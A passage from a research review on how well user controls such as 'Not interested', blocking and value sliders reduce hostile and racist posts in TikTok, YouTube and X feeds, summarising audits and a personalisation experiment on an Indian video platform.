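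In the second phase, the team used copies of the account to test ways of rejecting a subject, beginning with cooking. Over another 200 videos each, two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them and two pressed "Not interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the level for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking.

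This took only about ten presses per account, because the two accounts that pressed the button were shown 19 cooking videos between them (4.75% of 400).

The team then ran the full sequence five times for each subject. In the third phase, half the copies kept refusing videos on the subject and the other half went back to watching them. The researchers counted a relapse when an account that had gone back to watching got significantly more videos on the subject than its twin that was still refusing them.

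| Subject | Runs in which pressing clearly beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Pressing "Not interested" was usually better than skipping, and its effect was harder to undo, perhaps partly because it left fewer videos on the subject for the account to start watching again. The test for a relapse was also strict, so the team could have missed smaller ones. If the twin account that kept refusing cooking videos got 10 of them out of 200, the other account needed about 25 to count as having relapsed.

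The accounts that relapsed had stopped pressing the button and started watching the subject again, which gave TikTok new evidence of interest. A person who goes back to watching cookery videos may well want more of them. The experiment doesn't show whether rejected videos gradually return when a user only stops pressing the button, which is closer to what people complain about.

The team did not test hostile content, and the topics it did test were unusually easy to identify. It used ChatGPT to identify videos on each topic from text such as captions and hashtags, and ChatGPT's labels matched those of human raters about 95% of the time. If a language model can identify a betting video from its caption, TikTok's own software probably can too, but a racist joke with a harmless caption would be much harder to identify.

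Real users are also less persistent than these accounts, which rejected every video they identified as on the subject. *KuaiRand* is a set of viewing records from 27,000 users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The average user watched more than 7,000 videos, but only about 29% of users rejected or reported even one, according to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

### Earlier tests on YouTube

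Two older studies of YouTube reached very different conclusions. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) conducted the first, *Does This Button Work?*, for Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser. Their 22,722 volunteers installed an extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on each video. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension randomly chose one of YouTube's own buttons and pressed it in the background.

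The researchers concluded that YouTube's controls had some influence but that "this effect is negligible and most unwanted videos still slip through" (quoted in India TV, 2022). The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, according to de Boer's *How To Trick The YouTube Algorithm Into Serving You Better Content*. "Negligible" seems too harsh for that button, though it still let through more than half.

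In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four subjects, then tried 40 times to get rid of that subject using a single method. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, cutting the subject's share of homepage recommendations by 88% on average. "Don't recommend channel" cut it by 49%.

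The volunteers could keep watching videos like the ones they had rejected, while the automated accounts only rejected videos. The studies also measured different things. Mozilla checked whether later recommendations resembled a rejected video, and Liu's team counted how many were about a defined subject. Mozilla's result is probably closer to what ordinary users get, and Liu's is probably closer to what the button can do for someone who uses it relentlessly.

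One of Liu's four subjects, a list of channels from the "Alt-Right", comes close to hostile content. The Alt-Right promotes white nationalism and is often openly antisemitic. Its channels supplied 18% of homepage recommendations before the accounts pressed "Not interested" and none afterwards. The sample was small. Five accounts recorded ten recommendations each, so the 18% was nine videos out of 50. Deleting the Alt-Right videos from an account's viewing history also reduced the share from 20% to zero.

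This is encouraging for anyone trying to escape extremist channels they have watched. But about three-quarters of the Alt-Right recommendations came from channels the accounts had already watched, which YouTube could easily identify. Someone who never chose to watch racist videos has a different problem, because the hostile posts in their feed may come from strangers and cover many subjects.

No method significantly changed the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays. These seem to depend mainly on the video being watched, so a person who opens a hostile video to find out what is in it may get more recommendations like it, even if they have rejected similar videos before.

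Liu's team also surveyed American adults who use YouTube, and 44% did not know that "Not interested" existed. Those who had used it to remove unwanted videos rated its effectiveness 3.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for "Don't recommend channel". In the tests with automated accounts, however, "Not interested" was the more effective of the two. This may be because people notice more easily when a channel disappears than when a subject becomes less common.

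The YouTube and TikTok studies did not test Instagram or X. For Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added snowboarding to the topics in "Your Algorithm" and was surprised by how quickly the feed changed, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. This was one person's quick trial of adding a topic. Removing one is harder to judge because the user has to notice what is missing.

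### Why a control that works can still disappoint

If someone sees ten hostile posts a day and a button cuts that by 88%, she still sees about eight a week. The button has removed most of the posts, but she finds that they keep coming back. Kaplan and colleagues similarly did not think their own results contradicted users who had found the button useless.

Even an 88% cut is optimistic for hostile posts, because they don't all share a subject. One may be a news clip about a mosque, another a joke about a Black footballer, and a third a cookery video with an insult in the voiceover. If the system looks for posts on the same subject as the rejected one, rejecting the news clip will do little to keep out the other two. Le and colleagues' test with sad videos suggested that TikTok does personalise more by subject than by mood.

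The topic menus have the same limitation. A version that X tested in March 2026 listed politics, sports, gaming, cryptocurrency and several other subjects, but not hostility, according to Roboin's *X is testing a new feature that lets you customize topics* (2026). TikTok's topics include humour and current affairs, and racist posts could appear under either, along with many posts that nobody would object to.

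A user could instead reject all posts about the targeted group, but this might remove more than she wants. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 posts in a Black woman's feed are about Black people. Four of them are racist, and she enjoys the other 16, which include comedy, music and news from her community. If the control cuts all posts about Black people by 88%, the same reduction as on YouTube, she avoids between three and four racist posts but loses 14 that she liked, which arguably makes her feed worse.

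She might also undo the effect unintentionally. If the system treats all 20 posts as one subject, then each time she watches a Black comedian she is doing what the TikTok accounts did when they relapsed. Her wishes are consistent, but her rejections and her viewing become contradictory signals because the system doesn't distinguish a celebration from an attack.

Word filters are also imprecise. Filtering "Muslim" hides Eid greetings as well as abuse. Filtering a slur hides posts in which people reclaim it or report being called it, and misses coded phrases such as "Austrian artist". TikTok (2025) added an option that uses AI to filter related words too, and Engadget reports that it can catch disguised spellings such as "c@t" for "cat". That should help against slurs written with symbols. But if a user filters a group's name, filtering synonyms too will hide even more of the posts they want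 to see.

Blocking avoids these mistakes because the user picks the target, but it works on one account at a time. "Don't recommend channel" has a similar limit. When Liu's accounts used it, almost all the unwanted videos that remained came from channels they had not yet rejected. If the hostile posts a user sees came equally from 1,000 strangers, blocking 50 of them would remove only 5%. Blocking would remove far more if a few popular accounts produced most of the posts. This may sometimes happen, since Instagram showed both accounts in Marks's test several of the same antisemitic videos.

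People may also rarely use blocking. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people give feedback to feeds, 21 participants said they had used "Not interested" and only two said they had blocked someone. Some who used "Not interested" found that platforms responded slowly or not very well.

Lingering on an unwanted post also works against the user, because feeds treat viewing time as a sign of interest. Meta's listed signals for ranking Instagram recommendations include the time a user has spent on an author's posts over the past 84 days. The TikTok accounts that "skipped" a video left it within two seconds. A person may need longer than that to recognize a joke as antisemitic, so scrolling on in disgust may not count as skipping.

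Pressing "Not interested" may offset the effect of having watched a video. In the TikTok experiment, the accounts that pressed the button watched the video first, and their feeds still changed. A user who has watched a hostile video in shock would therefore probably do better to press the button than to scroll away. X's formula also counts a predicted "Not interested" heavily against a post.

These controls do little about comments, where most of the young people in the Goldsmiths survey had seen racism. Rejecting a post about football gives the system feedback on the post, not on the abuse in its comments. X applies muted words only to notifications and the home timeline, so a muted slur can still appear in the replies when the user opens a post.

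### Ranking posts by their values

Since topics describe hostility so badly, a feed could let users choose by the attitude a post expresses. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built controls of this kind for X. They used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tolerance, caring, equality, tradition and power. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post supports each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a slider for each value between −1 (less of it) and 1 (more of it), and the system sorts the posts by

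score = sum, over the 19 values, of (slider setting × strength of the value in the post)

The formula has the same form as X's own, with values in place of predicted reactions. Someone who wants less hostility might set tolerance and equality to 1. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Post | Tolerance | Equality | Safety of society | Score | Score if safety is also set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
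| Speech at an antiracist march | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Photo of a cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim that migrants endanger the country | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The post about the march ranks first, but the post attacking migrants ties with the cat post. Posts can't score below 0, so one that contradicts tolerance gets the same 0 as an unrelated one. The system breaks ties by keeping X's original order, which could put the attack above the cat. If the user also cares about public safety, the attack scores higher than the cat. She could give safety a negative setting, but that might push down flood warnings too.

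The sliders would also raise posts that oppose racism, including those that show racism in order to condemn it. Some users would welcome this, but it would not relieve the participants in Woodger and colleagues' study who already felt overwhelmed by footage of injustice.

Jahanbakhsh's team tested whether people could recognise the rearranged feeds. In the first experiment, 141 American X users filled in a questionnaire about their values. The system then sorted posts from their "For You" feeds by one of their most important values at a time. Participants saw the result beside X's original ranking, without labels, and chose which feed contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

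In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves and then tried to pick out their own feed, this time built from new posts. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall, and 72.6% of the time when they had changed only one slider. Feeds were harder to recognise when people had changed several sliders, perhaps because the values favoured different posts.

The sliders changed the feeds substantially. Among participants who could adjust all 19, the new order had almost no correlation with X's. But the team measured whether people recognised their values and did not count hostile posts, so nobody knows whether the sliders reduced their number. The system could also choose only from posts that X's ranking had already selected, so it could move a hostile post down but could not bring in posts from outside that selection.

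Results varied by value. Participants recognised feeds sorted by caring 90% of the time and by tolerance 82% of the time, though only 11 people tried tolerance. The value closest to an absence of hostility, which the researchers define as "avoiding upsetting or harming other people", had the lowest recognition rate of all 19, at 47%. With 17 people, this could be chance, but politeness may also be hard to see in a list of posts because it consists largely of what people don't say.

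Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote in June 2026 that the company had built many prototype feed controls with sliders and written prompts, as Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) reports. One that he showed let users set the share of topics such as science, gaming and sports. Bier doubted that people could express what they want from a feed through such settings. The prototype would not have let users turn down racist or other hostile posts, because its sliders adjusted topics rather than hostility.

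## Recordings of real users' feeds

Researchers study feeds shaped by years of real use by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that records what the platform shows them. On X, formerly Twitter, they can collect a person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, then ask the person about the posts.

Because both feeds belong to the same user at the same time, neither the user's history nor the day's news can explain a consistent difference between them. The volunteers are not a random sample, though, since many people wouldn't let a stranger's software read their feeds. Extensions also run mainly in desktop browsers, while most people scroll Instagram and TikTok on their phones, which is probably partly why the main studies of this kind concern Twitter or X.

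An early audit, by Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi in 2023, found that Twitter's ranking favoured toxic tweets. Smitha Milli and colleagues ran a similar audit at about the same time. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they point out that such results could arise because people prefer the more emotional tweets from the accounts they follow, in which case the feed would be giving them what they wanted. Milli's team therefore asked people whether they wanted the tweets.

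### What Twitter's ranking added in 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the top of each person's ranked feed while covering the screen, so that nobody saw the tweets early. The researchers fetched the latest tweets from the accounts the person followed at the same time.

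Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed, shuffled together. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether its author expressed hostility towards the other political side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table gives the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. A positive number means the ratings were higher in the ranked feed.

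| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Out-group hostility | +0.24 |
| Feeling towards the other political side | −0.17 |
| Feeling towards the reader's own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
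| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All of these differences remained significant after the team corrected for testing 26 outcomes. Readers' own politics could have influenced their judgements of authors, so the team also had GPT-4 label the tweets and found the same pattern.

Out-group hostility appeared in 46% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 38% of those in the chronological feed. That is an amplification of 21%, or eight more hostile tweets per hundred political ones. Most of the partisan hostility in the ranked feed would therefore have been there without the ranking, because the accounts people followed were already posting a lot of it.

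The ranked feed also showed people more tweets from their political opponents, whose share of political tweets rose from 11% to 16%. The share from the reader's own side rose only from 48% to 50%. Twitter's ranking therefore did not keep the two political sides apart. It might treat racial hostility differently, and personalisation could in theory protect minorities by keeping racist posts among racists.

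Some of these increases probably came from adding strangers' tweets to the feed rather than from the scoring itself. According to *twitter thoughts for you* (2026), a blogger's guide to using the site, Twitter claimed in 2023 that about half of the ranked feed came from followed accounts.

### Whether people wanted the political tweets

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they wanted its political tweets less than those in their chronological feed. This is evidence against the idea that the ranking shows people angry political tweets because they want them. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so at least for political tweets, time spent did not reliably show what people said they wanted.

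Some participants may have said they didn't want an insulting tweet but still been glad they read it. The study can't rule this out, but participants rated the ranked feed higher overall, so they weren't simply objecting to everything the software chose.

The team also built a "stated preference" feed from the answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. Each person's feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 they had rated, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, partisanship and out-group hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

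As a side effect, the new feed favoured the reader's own side. Almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The new feed also contained fewer tweets by political opponents, and some of the tweets it left out were presumably polite.

If the same pattern held for race, a Black user who was tired of racist posts would have attacks on her own group dropped from her feed. But stated preferences would keep such attacks in the feeds of people who like reading them.

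Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy in how ties are broken between tweets that a reader values equally. Suppose someone wants eight of the 20 tweets, is indifferent to seven and rejects five. The eight go into the feed, and two of the seven fill the last two places. Filling such places with tweets free of out-group hostility greatly reduced the hostility in the feed and avoided the tilt towards the reader's own side. But the pool contained only about 20 tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's ranking. A platform could choose from thousands, and might find more civil posts from the other side.

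There is also some evidence that ranking affects exposure to political groups differently from exposure to racial and religious ones. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to content from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. In Milli's data, ranking by stated preference increased exposure to content from people's own political group. Agan's result concerns whose posts people see, not how hostile the posts are, but it is a good reason not to assume that findings about Democrats and Republicans apply to race.

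The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 56% of them were Democrats, compared with 43% in a national survey of Twitter users. The recordings also show the feeds at only one point in time. If people had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, the chronological feed would contain more anger too, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

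X has replaced the system that Milli's team audited. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* describes the new system as a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which replaces older models and hand-written rules. The AI-run audit of X found that the ranked feed was still the more toxic one in November 2024, but that was also before X published the new system's code.

### Which accounts gained

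In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used Milli's recordings to find out whose tweets the ranking favoured. Since the sample leaned left, they matched each of 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They counted how many of these 376 people each account reached in each feed.

The ranked feeds concentrated attention on fewer accounts. About 22,900 accounts appeared in the matched participants' chronological feeds and 11,800 in their ranked feeds. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, appeared in 94 participants' chronological feeds and 179 participants' ranked feeds. News organisations such as the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but partisan commentators such as Jack Posobiec replaced them in the ranked feeds.

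Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than others, whichever party the reader supported. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for whether Musk had replied to or retweeted an account, what type of verification it had, and how it posted. Accounts that posted more agitating material gained visibility. Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained more visibility because of how they behaved and because Musk paid attention to them, not necessarily because of their politics.

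This fits the theory that the ranking rewards provocation from any side. Under that theory, an agitating style would benefit accounts that attack migrants as well as accounts that attack racists. Efstratiou's team describes the work as an account of what users saw, not a strict causal test. An account's style, its politics and Musk's interest in it are closely related, so statistical controls may not fully separate their effects.

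### Comparing feeds with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) later studied a broader mismatch between people and their feeds in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They recruited 715 Americans who were active on X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The participants filled in a questionnaire about the same 19 personal values that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used for their feed sliders. An extension collected each participant's two feeds, and a language model rated which values each post expressed.

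The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that a person followed, and checked which of them X promoted into the "For You" feed. This avoids the problem of strangers' posts in Milli's comparison and comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking. It also excludes hostile posts from strangers, which are most of what people complain about.

X tended to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to hold back posts about caring for others, being dependable, showing concern for all people and protecting nature. These results don't measure hostility, because an attack on migrants and an appeal for witnesses to a robbery can both express concern for the safety of society.

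To compare a feed with a person, the researchers used a rank correlation. It puts the values in order of their importance to the person, puts them in order again by how strongly the feed promotes them, and measures how well the two orders match:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values. An identical order gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Suppose there were only four values, and someone ranked them as in this invented example:

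| Value | Rank for the person | Rank in the feed's promotion | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Concern for all people | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety of society | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Tradition | 4 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.8, and this person's feed would promote nearly the reverse of what they care about.

The real figures were much milder. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. Among those posts, X slightly favored the ones that matched their values less well, with an average correlation of −0.15.

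Participants underestimated how poorly X's feed matched their own values. Their judgements of which values X promoted implied a weak positive correlation with their own (0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats), but the measured correlations were negative for both groups. This is some evidence, at least on values, against the common suspicion that users exaggerate how badly a feed treats them.

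### The proposed loop through replies

Epstein and colleagues think the mismatch arises because X treats angry replies as interest. Users object to posts that offend their values, so X shows them more of these posts, and they object again. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

To test this account, the researchers recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table compares the values in the posts participants reacted to with the values X promoted.

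| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| What X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What X promoted, second sample | −0.20 | 0.04 |

People's likes and reposts matched their values well, but their replies did not. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, both in their replies and in what X promoted, as the proposed loop would predict. A second, preregistered study confirmed the gap between the parties, though in that sample what X promoted slightly matched Republicans' values instead of clashing with them.

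Some accounts of the study overstate its results. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the work, claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite. Three of the researchers, in an article republished by Stuff, call X's heavy weighting of replies "the smoking gun", although they write in their paper that the loop still needs a causal test.

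The paper's caution is reasonable. Its data on what people did consists of 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 participants. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, split between two parties. The replies also came after the feeds they are supposed to explain, so they can only stand in for earlier replies that nobody recorded.

Causation could also run in the opposite direction. If X shows someone many posts that clash with their values, more of their replies will go to such posts, even if those replies have no effect on what X shows them.

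The gap between the parties could also arise without a loop. If X promoted tradition and rule-following equally to everyone, that would suit Republicans better on average, even if X had learned nothing from Democrats' arguments. The study offers some support for this, because the posts that got the most engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with, but declined to choose between the explanations.

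Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking a random half of their volunteers to stop replying to posts they object to for a few weeks, and recording everyone's feeds before and after. If the loop is real, the clashing posts should become rarer in that half's feeds. X could run a cleaner test by leaving predicted replies out of the score for some users.

### X's answer

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, admitted the day after this study appeared that angry replies had spread ragebait. He called the reply prediction the "largest contributor". His admission is better evidence for the loop than the 65 or so replies, because he had access to X's internal data and the admission did not flatter the company. But he published no figures and did not say whether the loop was stronger for Democrats.

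Bier also wrote that the finding was "no longer true", because the boost for friends' posts that X introduced in July had cut ragebait by roughly 90%. He gave a different reason for the change when he announced it. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he called it a "small tweak" to restore missing data about mutual follows, because without that data the replies felt like a "battleground" among strangers. The change could also have reduced ragebait, but a 90% cut would be surprisingly large for a small tweak.

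Bier's "15x" also seems inconsistent with the published code, which only quadruples the reply weight, from 5 to 20. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, friends' replies and reposts get no bonus. X may have used a larger number in July and lowered it before releasing the code in August, or Bier may have been speaking loosely.

The bonus doesn't lower the score of strangers' posts, so it can reduce ragebait only by lifting friends' posts above it. Its effect therefore depends on how many active friends a user has. In February 2026, the researcher Jonathan Stray found that only 16% of the posts in his "For You" feed came from people he followed, and two others who tried the same count got 5% and 11%, according to *twitter thoughts for you*. The guide's writer got 27% in April and 37% among the first 300 posts after the July change.

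In that last feed, the share of posts from accounts the writer didn't follow fell from 73% to 63%, a cut of about 14%. If ragebait fell in proportion, it would also have fallen by about 14%, far less than 90%. Other users noticed much bigger changes, and one reported that people they followed now made up 90% of their feed. If that user had started at Stray's 16%, strangers' posts would have fallen from 84% of the feed to 10%, a cut of 88%. Bier's figure is therefore plausible for people with many active mutual follows, provided that most ragebait comes from strangers and friends post little of it. Someone who mainly follows news outlets and celebrities would see little benefit.

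No outside test of the change's effect on ragebait appears to have been published. The count of followed accounts covers one person, didn't measure hostility, and spans three months in which X may have changed other things. But Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* includes a reporter's impression that, after Bier's statement, their feed was still full of right-leaning trolls, some of them angry that a shop in an American mall sold hijabs.

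Outsiders may now be able to test X's ranker directly instead of relying on impressions. When X released the larger body of code in August, its vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot. Researchers could then score the same posts for the same user with a reply weight of 5 and again with 20, and count how many hostile posts drop out of the top 50. They would still need realistic user histories and candidate posts, which volunteers' recordings could partly supply.

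### Recordings broken down by race, religion or sexuality

No published study appears to have used recorded feeds to compare how much hostile content reaches people of different races, religions or sexualities. That comparison would bear most directly on minority users' complaints, and some studies come close to it. Milli's team recorded participants' race and gender and reported some results by demographic group, but its measure of hostility was political. Epstein's team set quotas for ethnicity, but its paper compares only the parties.

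*Social-Annotate* (2026) presents a browser extension that researchers could use for such a study. It inserts a question under posts on X, Instagram, Bluesky and other platforms, asking the user whether the post contains hate speech. People in the targeted group could judge posts as they scroll, and their answers could identify coded insults that a text classifier misses.

Reusing the recordings from 2023 would probably not be enough, because attacks on any one minority are much rarer than partisan insults. Milli's data contain about 205,000 appearances of tweets in people's feeds, or roughly 127 per participant in each feed. Suppose 100 of the participants were Black, and 1 in 1,000 tweets in their chronological feeds was racist, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 in their ranked feeds. That would be an amplification of 50%, but the recordings would contain only about 13 racist tweets from the chronological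 feeds and 19 from the ranked feeds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Researchers would need about 78,000 tweets from each feed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At 127 tweets per person, that is about 600 Black participants. But 100 would be enough if each contributed about 800 tweets per feed, which is less than three days of scrolling at 300 posts a day. The true number of tweets needed would be higher, because posts in one person's feed tend to resemble each other and a single news event can cause a week of abuse. Recording over several months would mostly solve these problems.

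## Experiments that change what people are shown

Recordings can only compare feeds that a platform already offers. In an experiment, researchers change the feed for a randomly chosen group and compare that group's experience with everyone else's. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which took place on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million monthly users. Kalra calls the platform TipTop, an invented name. She worked with the company to stop personalising the feeds of about 2 million people, then measured how many toxic posts they saw. She also tried to identify the posts that attacked Muslims.

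### An Indian feed without personalisation

TipTop gained many of its users after India banned TikTok in 2020. Its main feed mixes images, text and videos, and greetings and religious posts are especially popular. Users rarely follow each other or post anything, and mostly look for things to send to friends on WhatsApp.

In February 2023, TipTop gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a "random" feed, while a comparison group of about 6 million kept the personalised one. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one, so they had no reason to act differently. The change lasted until the end of the year, but the published results cover only the first month and 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, 70% of them men.

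The random feed still used TipTop's recommendation software, which describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers, describes each post with a similar list, and recommends the posts that match the user best. For people given this feed, the software replaced their numbers each day with random ones close to the comparison group's average. The feed was no longer tailored to each user, but the software still relied on what it had learned about posts from people's engagement. If ranking for engagement gave everyone on TipTop more hostile posts, some of that increase could have remained in the random feed. The experiment is therefore a better test of personalisation than of engagement ranking as a whole.

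These are the averages per user over the month:

| | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the platform | 7.1 hours | 4.6 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

People with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, partly because they saw about 14% fewer posts of any kind. Toxic posts also made up a smaller share of what they viewed, 6.5% compared with 7.6% in the comparison group, which is another fall of about 14%. Together the two falls produce the 27% (0.856 × 0.856 = 0.733). Measured against the random feed, personalisation amplified toxic posts by 36% per person but by only 17% per hundred posts viewed.

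The random feed was unpopular. Kalra estimates that giving it to everyone would lose TipTop about 4 million rupees (less than $50,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. The estimate counts only the advertisements that people would not have seen that month, and leaves out the longer-term financial cost of annoying 200 million people.

### Heavy and light viewers

The 27% average combines very different effects on different users. Kalra sorted users into five groups by how much of their feed was toxic in December 2022, before the experiment began.

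| Toxic share of earlier feed | Toxic posts in a month, personalised | Toxic posts in a month, random | Toxic per 100 posts, personalised | Toxic per 100 posts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.6 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Second lowest | 15.0 | 15.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Middle | 21.2 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| Second highest | 28.0 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Highest | 37.6 | 19.0 | 10.8 | 7.8 |

The heaviest viewers of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them with the random feed. The lightest viewers saw 35% more, or about one extra toxic post every nine days. The toxic share ranged from 5.0% in the lowest group to 10.8% in the highest with personalisation, but only between 6.1% and 7.8% without it. Personalisation therefore showed more toxic posts to people who had already seen a lot of them, and fewer to people who had seen few.

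This fits the theory that a well-functioning personalised feed can protect people from material they avoid. It also means a single amplification figure for a whole platform can hide opposite effects on different users. If a regulator made TipTop switch off personalisation, people would see fewer toxic posts in total, but those who had seen the fewest would see more.

The lightest viewers used the app as much as before, while the heaviest viewed 23% fewer posts. In a survey after the experiment, heavier viewers of toxic posts who had been given the random feed also reported spending more time on other video apps, although this result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. TipTop's records can't show whether these viewers found toxic posts on those apps.

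In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, a summary of a talk at Oxford, Kalra (2026) attributes the 27% fall mainly to people with a strong interest in toxic posts using the platform less. The 2025 figures don't quite support that emphasis. The heaviest viewers saw 23% fewer posts, but the toxic share of those posts also fell by 28%, so the change in their feeds mattered at least as much as the drop in their use. Kalra still listed the study as a working paper in April 2026, under a new title, so a revised analysis may give a different split.

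### Which posts attacked Muslims

Kalra used Google's Perspective tool to score the Hindi text in about 20 million posts, including text inside images, and counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.2. She chose this low cut-off to catch as many hateful posts as possible, though it also flagged more harmless ones.

Hindi-reading students at Brown University labelled a sample of posts to check the method. The method did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.39 out of a possible 1. The F1 score combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that are flagged.

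The posts that Kalra prints as examples, in English translation, show some of the difficulties:

- A post accusing a Muslim tea seller of serving pilgrims tea made with urine scored 0.479, so it counted as toxic.
- A post calling politicians in the state of Bihar thieves of temples, coal and land scored 0.361. It also counted as toxic, though it attacks no minority.
- A post declaring that anyone who stays silent while their religion is attacked is already dead scored 0.174. It counted as non-toxic, though some readers might take it as a call to confront another religious group.

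To get closer to anti-Muslim hostility, she repeated the analysis on toxic posts that TipTop had classed as political. She reports that most toxic political posts on the platform are anti-Muslim. People given the random feed saw and shared fewer of these posts, with the largest reductions among the heaviest viewers of toxic content.

The lightest viewers saw more toxic posts overall with the random feed, but not more toxic political posts. Kalra isn't sure why, and suggests that TipTop may have changed what it classed as political. The evidence that personalisation shields some users therefore applies to toxic posts in general, and may not apply to anti-Muslim ones. TipTop may also have classed some anti-Muslim posts as news or religion instead of politics, perhaps including the one about the tea seller.

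The result also depends on the toxicity cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.2, the toxic share of the average user's views fell from 7.4% to 6.8%, but with 0.3 it fell only from 3.0% to 2.9%. With 0.4, the strictest that Kalra tried, it rose slightly, from 0.30% to 0.33%. Personalisation seems to have given people more of the moderately abusive posts but slightly fewer of the most abusive ones. Perhaps even people who enjoy rude political jokes tend to scroll past open abuse, so the software showed them less of it. The rise is tiny in absolute terms, but it is a reason not to assume that the 27% applies to the worst posts.

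### What the experiment leaves open about Muslim users

The study measures how many hostile posts reached TipTop's users overall. Kalra lists the users' location, gender, age and language among her data, but not their religion, so her results can't show whether personalisation changed how many anti-Muslim posts Muslims saw.

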